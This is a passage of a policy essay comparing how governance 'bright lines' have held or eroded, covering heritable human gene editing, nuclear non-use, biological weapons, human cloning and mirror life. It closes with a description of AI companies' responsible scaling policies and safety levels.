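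No US statute prohibits making a gene-edited baby. Instead, the United States relies on a rider of roughly 100 words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for about a decade. Anyone who wants to test a new biological product on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial may normally start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. It also treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never begin.

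Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University, a co-author of the critique of Asilomar discussed earlier, says in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for discussion. But the rider lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The House's bill for fiscal year 2027 keeps it as Section 734, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. The rider also stops the FDA from considering evidence, even if a company had excellent safety data on embryo editing. NIH's recombinant DNA rules, by contrast, eventually came with a procedure for amending them.

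British law lets clinics implant only "permitted" embryos, meaning those whose nuclear and mitochondrial DNA has not been altered. It also lets researchers edit embryos in the laboratory under a licence. In China, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime since 2021.

### Britain's definition of genetic modification

The British rule has one exception, which lets doctors replace faulty mitochondria. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Some women carry faults in these genes that can kill their children. British doctors have treated such women by fertilising the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and its mitochondria mostly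 from the donor. A girl will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

Mitochondrial donation makes an inherited genetic change by any ordinary reading. In 2014 the Department of Health said there was no agreed definition of "genetic modification" and adopted a working one that covered only heritable changes to nuclear DNA. This excluded mitochondrial donation, although the government accepted that its effects would pass down the generations. The fertility specialist Robert Winston, who supported the policy, objected that of course the procedure was genetic modification. The House of Commons approved the regulations allowing it in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128.

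This was a redefinition, though an unusually open one. Expert panels had reviewed the technique's safety, the HFEA had consulted the public, and Parliament had foreseen such an exception when it amended the law in 2008. Ministers could have said plainly that they were allowing one kind of inherited change because the diseases were terrible and the genes involved do not shape a person's traits, but under the working definition they did not have to. An American academy panel took the opposite approach in 2016 and recommended using only male embryos at first. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so the change would not have been inherited.

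In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births from mitochondrial donation. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the newborns' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent, well below the level that usually causes disease. Britain has not extended the exception to nuclear DNA in the eleven years since the vote. That counts against the theory that every exception leads to further ones, although nobody had a safe way to edit nuclear DNA during those years.

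### From a ban to a list of conditions

In the 1980s the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy refused to consider germline proposals. Three later documents replaced that refusal with conditions. The organisers of an international summit in Washington issued the first in December 2015, after Chinese researchers had edited human embryos in the laboratory. The US National Academies published *Human Genome Editing* in 2017. An international commission convened by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in 2020.

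| | 2015 summit | 2017 report | 2020 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | "Irresponsible to proceed" unless and until conditions are met | Trials could be allowed under strict oversight | No pregnancy until editing in embryos is reliable, then a narrow first use |
| Safety | Resolve the relevant safety and efficacy issues | Credible data on risks and benefits, with follow-up over generations | Precise changes, made efficiently and reliably, without unwanted ones |
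| Public agreement | "Broad societal consensus" on the proposed use | Continuing public participation and reassessment | Extensive public dialogue before a country decides |
| Purpose | Left open | Preventing serious disease | Preventing serious disease caused by a single gene |
| Who qualifies | Left open | People with no reasonable alternative | Couples with no chance, or a very poor one, of a healthy child genetically related to both |

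The safety conditions became stricter as the documents became more specific, but the condition on public agreement became weaker. If half of a country's people still objected to heritable editing after years of meetings, editing there would be irresponsible under the 2015 wording, whereas under the 2017 wording regulators would have to listen to the objectors but could then proceed.

The 2020 commission also set a numerical limit. Couples who can produce some healthy embryos would qualify only if they expected no more than a quarter of their embryos to be unaffected and had already tried embryo testing at least once without success. An inspector could check these conditions, but the whole scheme also depends on the term "serious disease", which is a standard that requires judgment.

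Nobody in 2015 had promised a permanent ban, and the summit had called for the subject to be revisited regularly, so a defender could call all this honest revision. But the safety worry was still unanswered when the academies described a route to clinical use, and some objections had dropped out of the discussion. No laboratory result can answer the objection that people have a right to inherit genes nobody has altered, and the published conditions contain no rebuttal of it.

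### He Jiankui's breach

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR. He Jiankui wanted to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. A court later revealed that there was a third child. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* recounts that the court convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000).

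The experiment breached a 2003 rule from China's health ministry that forbade fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, though no criminal law dealt with the act specifically. It would also have failed the 2017 conditions, because the children had no disease to prevent and doctors already had ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting them.

The organisers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that week, called the experiment irresponsible. In the same statement, they said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials of inherited edits.

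China amended Article 336 of its criminal code to make it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos in people or animals. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls the change a retrospective justification for He Jiankui's prison sentence. In 2024 the science ministry also issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research on germline editing.

Japan had relied on guidelines that forbade placing an edited embryo in a womb but carried no penalties, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST, 2025). In July 2026 its parliament turned the ban into law. Offenders face up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026). The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which closes a gap before anyone could use it. Basic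 research remains legal.

South Africa moved towards permitting heritable editing in 2024, when its research ethics council included a section on it in its guidelines, but the council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes an October 2026 national dialogue on the circumstances, "if any", in which the country should allow the practice.

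### Two embryo studies in 2026

Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to join the broken ends. Early human embryos repair these breaks poorly and may lose large pieces of a chromosome or the whole chromosome. Base editing nicks only one strand and chemically converts one DNA letter into another.

In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) in Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tested the newer method on embryos that were not meant for pregnancy. They targeted *PCSK9*, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin, because researchers had already studied all three closely in body cells.

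The team looked for the *PCSK9* edit in 77 cells from 13 embryos that had received the editor as a protein. The edit was in both copies of the gene in 61 per cent of the cells, in one copy in 23 per cent and in neither in 16 per cent. About a third of the protein-treated embryos developed to a later stage, some to the point where a clinic could implant them. None of the 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA got past the first few divisions.

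Unwanted edits depended heavily on the guide molecule that directs the editor to its target. With the haemoglobin guide, the team found edits at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, and 37 per cent of the DNA readings at the worst site carried one. With the *PCSK9* guide, they found edits at only one wrong site, at a rate below 1 per cent.

Seven of the nine embryos in which the team could compare several cells were mosaics. The fertilised eggs had already copied their chromosomes when the team injected the editor, so it had four copies of the gene to change instead of two and often missed some. The team thinks injecting it earlier, within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, would help.

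Mosaicism is hard to detect in an embryo that a clinic wants to keep alive, because a biopsy can remove only a few cells. If 20 per cent of an embryo's cells carry a harmful edit and the clinic samples five at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Real biopsies are less informative, because clinics take cells from the layer that forms the placenta rather than the fetus.

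The June preprint reported no large deletions after base editing. By the time *Nature* published the study on 9 September, the researchers had found some, though far fewer than CRISPR causes, and the title no longer included the phrase "without chromosomal alterations". AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that in some experiments every cell of the embryo carried the intended edit. But Columbia University Irving Medical Center's own announcement, *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, says the method "is not safe to use in the clinic". The preprint's most reassuring result was reversed in three months, which is a good reason not to decide whether to move a line based on a first report alone.

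Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Cambridge used base editing for a different purpose, switching off a gene called *NANOG* in donated IVF embryos to find out what it does. Without it, the cells that later form the body could not develop properly, while those that form the placenta and yolk sac still could. In mice, losing the gene also damages the yolk sac, so mouse experiments could not have shown what it does in human embryos. The university says the team worked under an HFEA licence and grew the embryos for at most six and a half days, less than half the legal limit.

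Neither team broke the law. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the Columbia researchers may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" limiting embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and called the work "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Egli disagreed, pointing out that the study had demonstrated toxicity, and that nobody could justify such a risk without a medical need. The agreement can't have been very strict, since Egli's own laboratory first tried CRISPR on embryos about ten years ago and researchers in Oregon have edited them too. An unwritten agreement like this is not a bright line, because observers could easily disagree about whether it ever existed.

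Funding is a clearer sign of change. For three decades Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Columbia's work therefore relied on other sources, including a Czech research institute and Genomic Prediction, a company that sells genetic tests for IVF embryos. The ban still binds federal agencies, but it cannot stop privately funded work and leaves the government with less control over it. Megan Allyse, a bioethicist, noted that universities usually send privately funded embryo research through ethical review, though no law requires them to.

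### The companies

Four American companies have shown interest in editing embryos for use in pregnancies. Undark covered them into the spring of 2026, and *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported on the newest in September.

| Company | What it says it wants | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | To find out whether editing can safely correct "devastating genetic conditions" | Active, with the Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong as an investor. Reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates |
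| Manhattan Genomics | To prevent thousands of diseases, and to have Congress revise the rider | Closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders |
| Bootstrap Bio | To make genetic technology as common as eyeglasses, including for intelligence | Considered trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras |
| Origin Genomics | To show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks | Founded by Cathy Tie of Manhattan Genomics. Says it will work only in the United States |

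None of them has announced a pregnancy. They also face private licensing terms. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, forbids its licensees to use either method to change the human germline. A private contract can also be a bright line, although the institute could presumably rewrite it without a public vote.

Established gene therapy companies want to keep the line against heritable editing. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and developers of cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year moratorium on it. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call in August 2026, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. These reasons are serious, but the industry also has something to lose. A badly injured baby could turn the public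 against all gene editing, including the somatic treatments that this line helped make acceptable.

### The case for allowing it

Advocates of editing usually begin with couples whom embryo testing cannot help. If both parents have two faulty copies of a gene, as two people with sickle cell disease do, every embryo will inherit the disease. Editing might be their only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both of them. Undark cites an estimate of fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States for 19 single-gene disorders, but sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, may have thousands of these couples.

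Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would begin with these couples and later include some who produce few embryos. If each embryo has an even chance of carrying a disease and a woman has only three, there is a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) that all three carry it. Repairing an embryo might spare her another round of IVF. But doctors would have to edit before they could test, so they would also edit healthy embryos, which the 2020 commission's conditions for a first use were meant to prevent.

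Another argument is that editing embryos could cost less than treating patients later. In a 2024 blog post, before co-founding Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Somatic gene therapies routinely cost millions per patient, and doctors have to get the editor into a great many cells. Egli agrees that correcting a gene in the embryo would be far more efficient, if anyone could do it safely.

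Tie, an entrepreneur, argues for working openly and told NPR (2025), "We want to be the company that does this in the light." The argument has some force, since a ban in one country can lead determined people to move to another with weaker rules. But it could also be used to justify permitting almost anything that someone might do abroad.

Other advocates openly want enhancement. Bootstrap Bio asks on its website why only the smart should "have access to smart genes". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded a nonprofit that promotes germline engineering, hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of surviving artificial intelligence. At a conference the nonprofit held in 2025, Max Berry, a biotechnology founder, showed a slide reading "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Berry reasoned that embryo testing already deals with nearly all serious genetic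 disease.

Berry's point is a problem for the medical advocates, because a dozen American births a year could not support several companies. Even at a million dollars each, they would bring in only $12 million a year, so investors who want a return have a reason to hope for wider use. The medical exception may be justified on its own merits and still be the kind of modest step that Evans expects to damage a line most. Scientists doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing, but companies could still sell attempts to improve it.

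Supporters cite a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries in which majorities in every country favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In 16 of those countries, majorities called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. People who hold both views favour the treatment but object to the research needed to develop it, so the survey is poor evidence of public permission.

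### Which of the lines has eroded

Evans argues that the germline barrier has fallen, and the record largely supports this claim about the moral consensus. NIH's committee refused to consider inherited edits in the 1980s, and by 2020 the academies were describing who should get them first. In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research classed pregnancies with edited embryos as not permitted for now because they are unsafe. It put reproductive cloning in a separate category for practices that lack a good rationale or are widely considered unethical. Even the organised opposition now asks for a ten-year moratorium. A moratorium is easy to check, but people who ask for a fixed period partly concede that inherited edits could be acceptable afterwards.

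This was erosion, because the consensus weakened before anyone had answered the worries behind it. The Columbia results show that the safety worry was still justified in 2026, and the enhancement companies are roughly what Paul Ramsey feared. Some of the old arguments may have been bad, as the comparison with embryo testing suggests, but the academies mostly did not refute them. They relied almost entirely on safety instead, and a ban that rests on safety alone will be hard to defend once somebody builds a gene editor that is safe enough.

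The professional guidelines weakened in the same way when they stopped requiring a broad societal consensus, though South Africa's reversal shows that this weakening can be stopped. The wording of the public funding rules hasn't changed, but private money has made them somewhat less effective.

Laws against inherited gene edits have not weakened. Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly permitted such pregnancies. China and Japan have since added criminal penalties, and no regulator has approved a clinical use. Some of this restraint has been easy because no responsible doctor would yet want to try it, much as the fourteen-day limit was easy to obey before 2016. One scientist did try, and he went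 to prison. The American ban is the most vulnerable of these laws because Congress could end it by leaving a hundred words out of a spending bill.

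## Lines that have held against nuclear use, biological weapons and human cloning

Much has been written about the fourteen-day limit, the recombinant DNA rules and the ban on inherited edits, largely because people have loosened them or are trying to. If governments and scientists had drawn 100 lines since 1945 and 20 had given way, someone who looked up the famous disputes would mostly find those 20, and might conclude that lines nearly always fail, though only one in five had.

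Studying only the lines that failed also makes it hard to tell why they failed. In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes re-examined the belief that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow, which was based on a few fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan. When she included countries that had grown slowly, the relationship largely disappeared. Similarly, researchers wanted to cross all three of the lines above, but that explains little about why those lines failed unless people were less keen to cross the lines that held.

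The lines against using nuclear weapons, possessing biological weapons and cloning babies are some of the missing cases. They mainly test the claim's fourth premise, that lines later lose force. Physicists' permission to build the bomb, for example, did not depend on its staying unused.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. Nuclear weapons have now gone unused in war for 81 years, even when wars were going badly for countries that had them. In 1973, as Schelling pointed out, Golda Meir did not authorise nuclear strikes on the Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, although no civilians were nearby. The Soviet Union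 fought a long and disastrous war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

In his Nobel lecture, posted on LessWrong as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, Schelling says that nuclear weapons are different simply because an established convention treats them as different. Destructive power alone cannot explain the line against using them. By the end of the 1950s the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional explosives, and some military planners thought the line should not apply to the small ones.

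As with poison gas, rival countries can settle on using no nuclear weapons without negotiating, but there is no similarly obvious limit once they use a few. A country that saw one small nuclear bomb hit a warship could not tell whether the next would hit a city.

Some American leaders saw the convention forming and wanted to end it. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Schelling quotes Secretary of State John Foster Dulles as believing that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". In a blog post on the lecture, Peter Levine recounts that Dulles complained of a "false distinction" and that President Eisenhower declared nuclear weapons available and "conventional" in wartime. If that view had prevailed, small nuclear bombs would have been redefined as ordinary weapons. But in 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon".

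The usual explanation for nuclear non-use is deterrence, the idea that leaders hold back because they fear retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls this "either wrong or incomplete", though she allows that luck played some part. Her later book examines four times American leaders considered using the bomb: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* argues that a moral prohibition made nuclear use "practically unthinkable", and attributes the prohibition to the anti-nuclear movement, Cold War power politics and pressure from countries without the bomb.

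Sceptics think prudence explains each case. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies and few targets worth a nuclear bomb, and the United States could defeat Iraq without one. Tannenwald herself sets out two rival theories. Realists think any tradition of non-use reflects the interests of the most powerful states. Rationalists accept that a taboo may exist, but think a convention is obviously sensible when weapons are so destructive that no defence is possible. Officials may leave an option undiscussed because it is unthinkable or because they all know it would be foolish, so the records can't fully settle the question.

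Luck is also hard to rule out. By the rule of three, 81 years without nuclear use are compatible with an annual chance of use as high as 3/81, or nearly 4 per cent.

Survey experiments suggest that the public's aversion to nuclear use is fairly weak. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory building nuclear weapons. About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half preferred it when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work.

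In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents about a hypothetical war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 56 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When the strike would kill two million civilians, 48 per cent still preferred it, and 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it.

*Nuclear Shibboleths*, a critique of this research, calls the evidence "impressive, if contested" but objects that the research sorts every reason for restraint into self-interest or morality, which obscures other routes to non-use. Survey respondents also decide in minutes and face no consequences. Still, the surveys are good evidence that public opinion would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons.

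### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing, acquiring, transferring and stockpiling biological weapons. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) notes that the treaty has no independent inspection body. NIH's advisory committee relied on the treaty in 1982 when it declined to write its own ban on weapons work.

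The ban on biological weapons is total, but what it covers depends partly on purpose. It applies to germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same flask of anthrax can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in an arms factory, so two inspectors might disagree about it.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no leader admitted that the programme had existed until Boris Yeltsin did in 1992.

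The convention survived a breach this large partly because the Soviet government never defended what it was doing. A government that hides a weapon and lies about it concedes that the rule applies. Had the Soviets built theirs openly and given reasons, they would have been asking other governments to drop the rule. Yeltsin later disowned the programme instead of justifying it.

Other governments also had little reason to copy it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because germs act slowly and unpredictably and it already had nuclear weapons. South Africa's programme in the 1980s, which Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* mentions, was also secret.

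The norm against openly having biological weapons has survived, but compliance is much harder to judge. For two decades the convention appeared to be working while one of its leading members ignored it, and an outsider today would have trouble telling whether that was happening again. UN Secretary-General António Guterres credited the treaty with helping to prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years, but said in the same message that it provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Governments are still negotiating over that gap. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that after their August session they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

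### Cloned babies

To clone an adult animal, researchers replace an egg's nucleus with one from the adult's body cells and put the resulting embryo in a womb. Scottish scientists announced the first mammal cloned this way, Dolly the sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries responded by banning the cloning of babies.

In November 2001 Britain's High Court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. Ministers changed the law to keep the line where people had thought it was, whereas they later relied on the law's wording to allow mitochondrial donation.

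Countries failed to agree on an international treaty against human cloning. France and Germany proposed a ban on reproductive cloning in 2001, and hardly any government wanted cloned babies. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also forbid cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, that asks countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Governments can disagree about which forms that covers. A treaty that left research cloning to each country would probably have won far more support.

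The line against human cloning has held anyway. In 2002 Clonaid, a company with ties to the Raelian religious movement, said it had cloned a baby but never produced evidence. The American record suggests that bans are not the main reason the line has held. The House voted for a federal ban on human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed it, and still nobody is known to have cloned a child in the United States.

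Cloning fails too often for a responsible doctor to try it on humans. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported two healthy cloned monkeys after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Few people seem to want a cloned child anyway, since infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Some pet owners do want cloned dogs, and companies sell them for tens of thousands of dollars. The bans on human cloning have therefore met very little pressure, and their survival is little evidence of whether they would hold if the procedure were safe and many patients wanted it.

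### A line against mirror life

Scientists have recently proposed a line against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form to build their DNA and only one to build their proteins. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise germs partly by molecular shape (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. The group, which included researchers who had hoped to make a mirror organism, concluded that nobody should create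 one unless compelling evidence of safety emerges.

At Asilomar, biologists had accepted weakened bacteria as a way to continue their experiments. Adamala and colleagues rejected that solution, arguing that someone could fairly easily remove a weakened mirror bacterium's safeguards. They wanted no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicines or other research, and thought most work on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue.

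The danger of mirror life is still in dispute. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should still work. Speakers at a 2026 National Academies workshop also pointed to large uncertainties and to disagreement among experts about the risk.

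In 2026 the proposal began to enter official policy. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and it says stopping all research in the wider category would take legislation. No treaty specifically forbids mirror life. BBC Science Focus reported in July that no group was known to be trying to create it, and that experts expected the technical obstacles to take another 10 to 30 years to overcome.

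The hardest question is where to draw the line. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that a line drawn at a living mirror bacterium may come too late to contain one. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". An earlier candidate is the mirror ribosome, the machinery a mirror cell would need to make proteins. Some scientists would stop there, while others see it as a useful tool that is nowhere near a living cell.

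Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* argues for stopping far enough short of a mirror organism that malicious groups could not complete the remaining steps, even if this means giving up some useful science. Gérard Escher preferred clear and narrow red lines at a 2026 panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow line is easier to agree on, but Kalra and colleagues give a strong reason for a wide one, which is that nobody could loosen the limit on mirror life, see what happens and tighten it again.

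Restraint has been easy so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that mirror bacteria appear to lack substantial benefits, and Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites an estimate that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Oehm thinks some possible lines are already eroding as research on components advances. Nobody has adopted these lines, so they cannot strictly erode, but researchers can pass the points where they would have been drawn.

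### Comparing the lines on five features

The table sets these four lines beside the three that people have loosened or are pressing to loosen.

| Line | Sharpness | Visibility of a breach | Demand for crossing | Who would profit | Neighbouring activity it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | High | Immediate | Occasional, in wars going badly | Doubtful, given the risk of retaliation | Conventional war, keeping nuclear weapons |
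| Biological weapons | Moderate, since purpose matters | Low | Weak, with exceptions such as the Soviet Union | Secret military programmes | Vaccines and defensive research |
| Cloned babies | High | Low unless someone announces it | Very weak | A few clinics | Research cloning in some countries |
| Mirror life | High for the organism, low for its parts | Uncertain | Weak | Hardly anyone | Mirror molecules |
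| Fourteen days | High | Low without inspection | Strong since 2016 | Embryo researchers | Earlier embryo research |
| Recombinant DNA levels | Mostly high | Low without inspection | Strong from the start | Biologists, later companies | Experiments at lower levels |
| Inherited edits | Fairly high | Low unless someone announces it | Growing | Start-ups and some parents | Somatic editing |

The lines that have held are not always sharper than those that have come under pressure. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research is very sharp but under pressure, while the vaguer treaty on biological weapons has lasted half a century. Every line also permits a neighbouring activity, which may help people agree on it, as the failed cloning treaty suggests, but because all the lines share this feature, it can't explain why some last longer. Visibility probably helps protect the nuclear line, since nobody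 could use a bomb and deny it. The biological weapons norm, however, may have survived partly because the Soviet breach stayed hidden.

The lines that have held differ from those that gave way mostly in who wants to cross them. Embryologists and molecular biologists wanted to do the forbidden work, stood to gain from it and advised the bodies that set the rules. No profession of similar standing is asking to spread anthrax, clone babies or build mirror bacteria. A line may last when few people with influence over it would gain by crossing it. The line against nuclear use fits this explanation least well, because generals and presidents have influence over it and have sometimes been tempted to cross it. That makes it the best evidence that a line can hold even when powerful people want to cross it.

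Seven cases cannot establish this. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so at least 25 combinations have no example here. Demand and profit rise and fall together in almost every row, so we can't tell which matters more, and the lines against cloning and mirror life have hardly been tested. Anyone comparing famous cases whose outcomes are known can also usually find some feature that fits those outcomes. The hypothesis would be doubtful if an influential profession had badly wanted to cross a line for decades and had been able to, but had not crossed it.

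## AI safety levels modelled on laboratory containment

Limits seem to last longest when few people with influence over them want to cross them. AI companies' limits face nearly the opposite conditions, because the companies wrote those limits themselves and earn money by building more capable systems.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). They were "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which are closely related to the P1 to P4 grades for recombinant DNA. A chess program was ASL-1 because it clearly could not cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophe would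 be ASL-3 and need stronger safeguards. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later.

The policy rested on Anthropic's promise that, if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until they were in place.

### How a test result leads to a safeguard

To test whether a model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, testers first remove or bypass its training to refuse such requests. They do this because a thief who stole the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) could do the same cheaply. They then give the model good prompts and tools and ask it, for example, to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. If it does well, they may run slower tests, such as comparing how far people get with and without the model.

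A worrying result makes two kinds of safeguard compulsory. One kind stops customers from misusing the model, for instance with programs that block dangerous questions and answers. The other makes the model's weights hard to steal. The 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy allowed training to continue with only the protection against theft, but required both kinds before the model could be released.

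A model's abilities grow during training, so the timing of the tests matters. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold so low that a model would need a further sixfold increase to become dangerous. If a model showed no warning signs when tested at 100 units of effective compute but reached the warning threshold at 101, the next test would come at 400 units, before the danger point at about 606.

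Parts of this scheme were bright lines. Anyone with the records could check the intervals, and one trigger for ASL-3 was a 50 per cent success rate on a fixed list of tasks related to self-replication. But Anthropic would have to judge for itself whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of misuse.

### What other companies promised

OpenAI issued the first version of its own policy in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards against severe harm for any model with "High" ability in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, or in improving AI itself. Safeguards against dangers from release must be in place before OpenAI deploys the model. A model with "Critical" ability also needs safeguards during development.

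Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which called the thresholds "critical capability levels". Google said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. Because Google could take those other steps instead of pausing, its promise to stop was weaker than Anthropic's.

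The same month, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies including these three promised to publish thresholds for severe risks. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The promise was clear, but each company would choose its own thresholds.

### Whether the levels won permission

Governments were discussing restrictions when these policies appeared, but few came as close to acting as the Cambridge council had in 1976. In September 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline, rather than a bill, for licensing developers of advanced AI. California's legislature went further in August 2024 and passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected mainly that the bill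 singled out models by cost and size, and did not cite the companies' promises as his reason.

A clearer attempt to replace law with promises came in Europe. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, but the EU's AI Act imposed binding duties. The British government came closest to granting permission. In February 2024 it said it would consider binding rules if voluntary measures proved inadequate, but it had no bill ready to withdraw in exchange.

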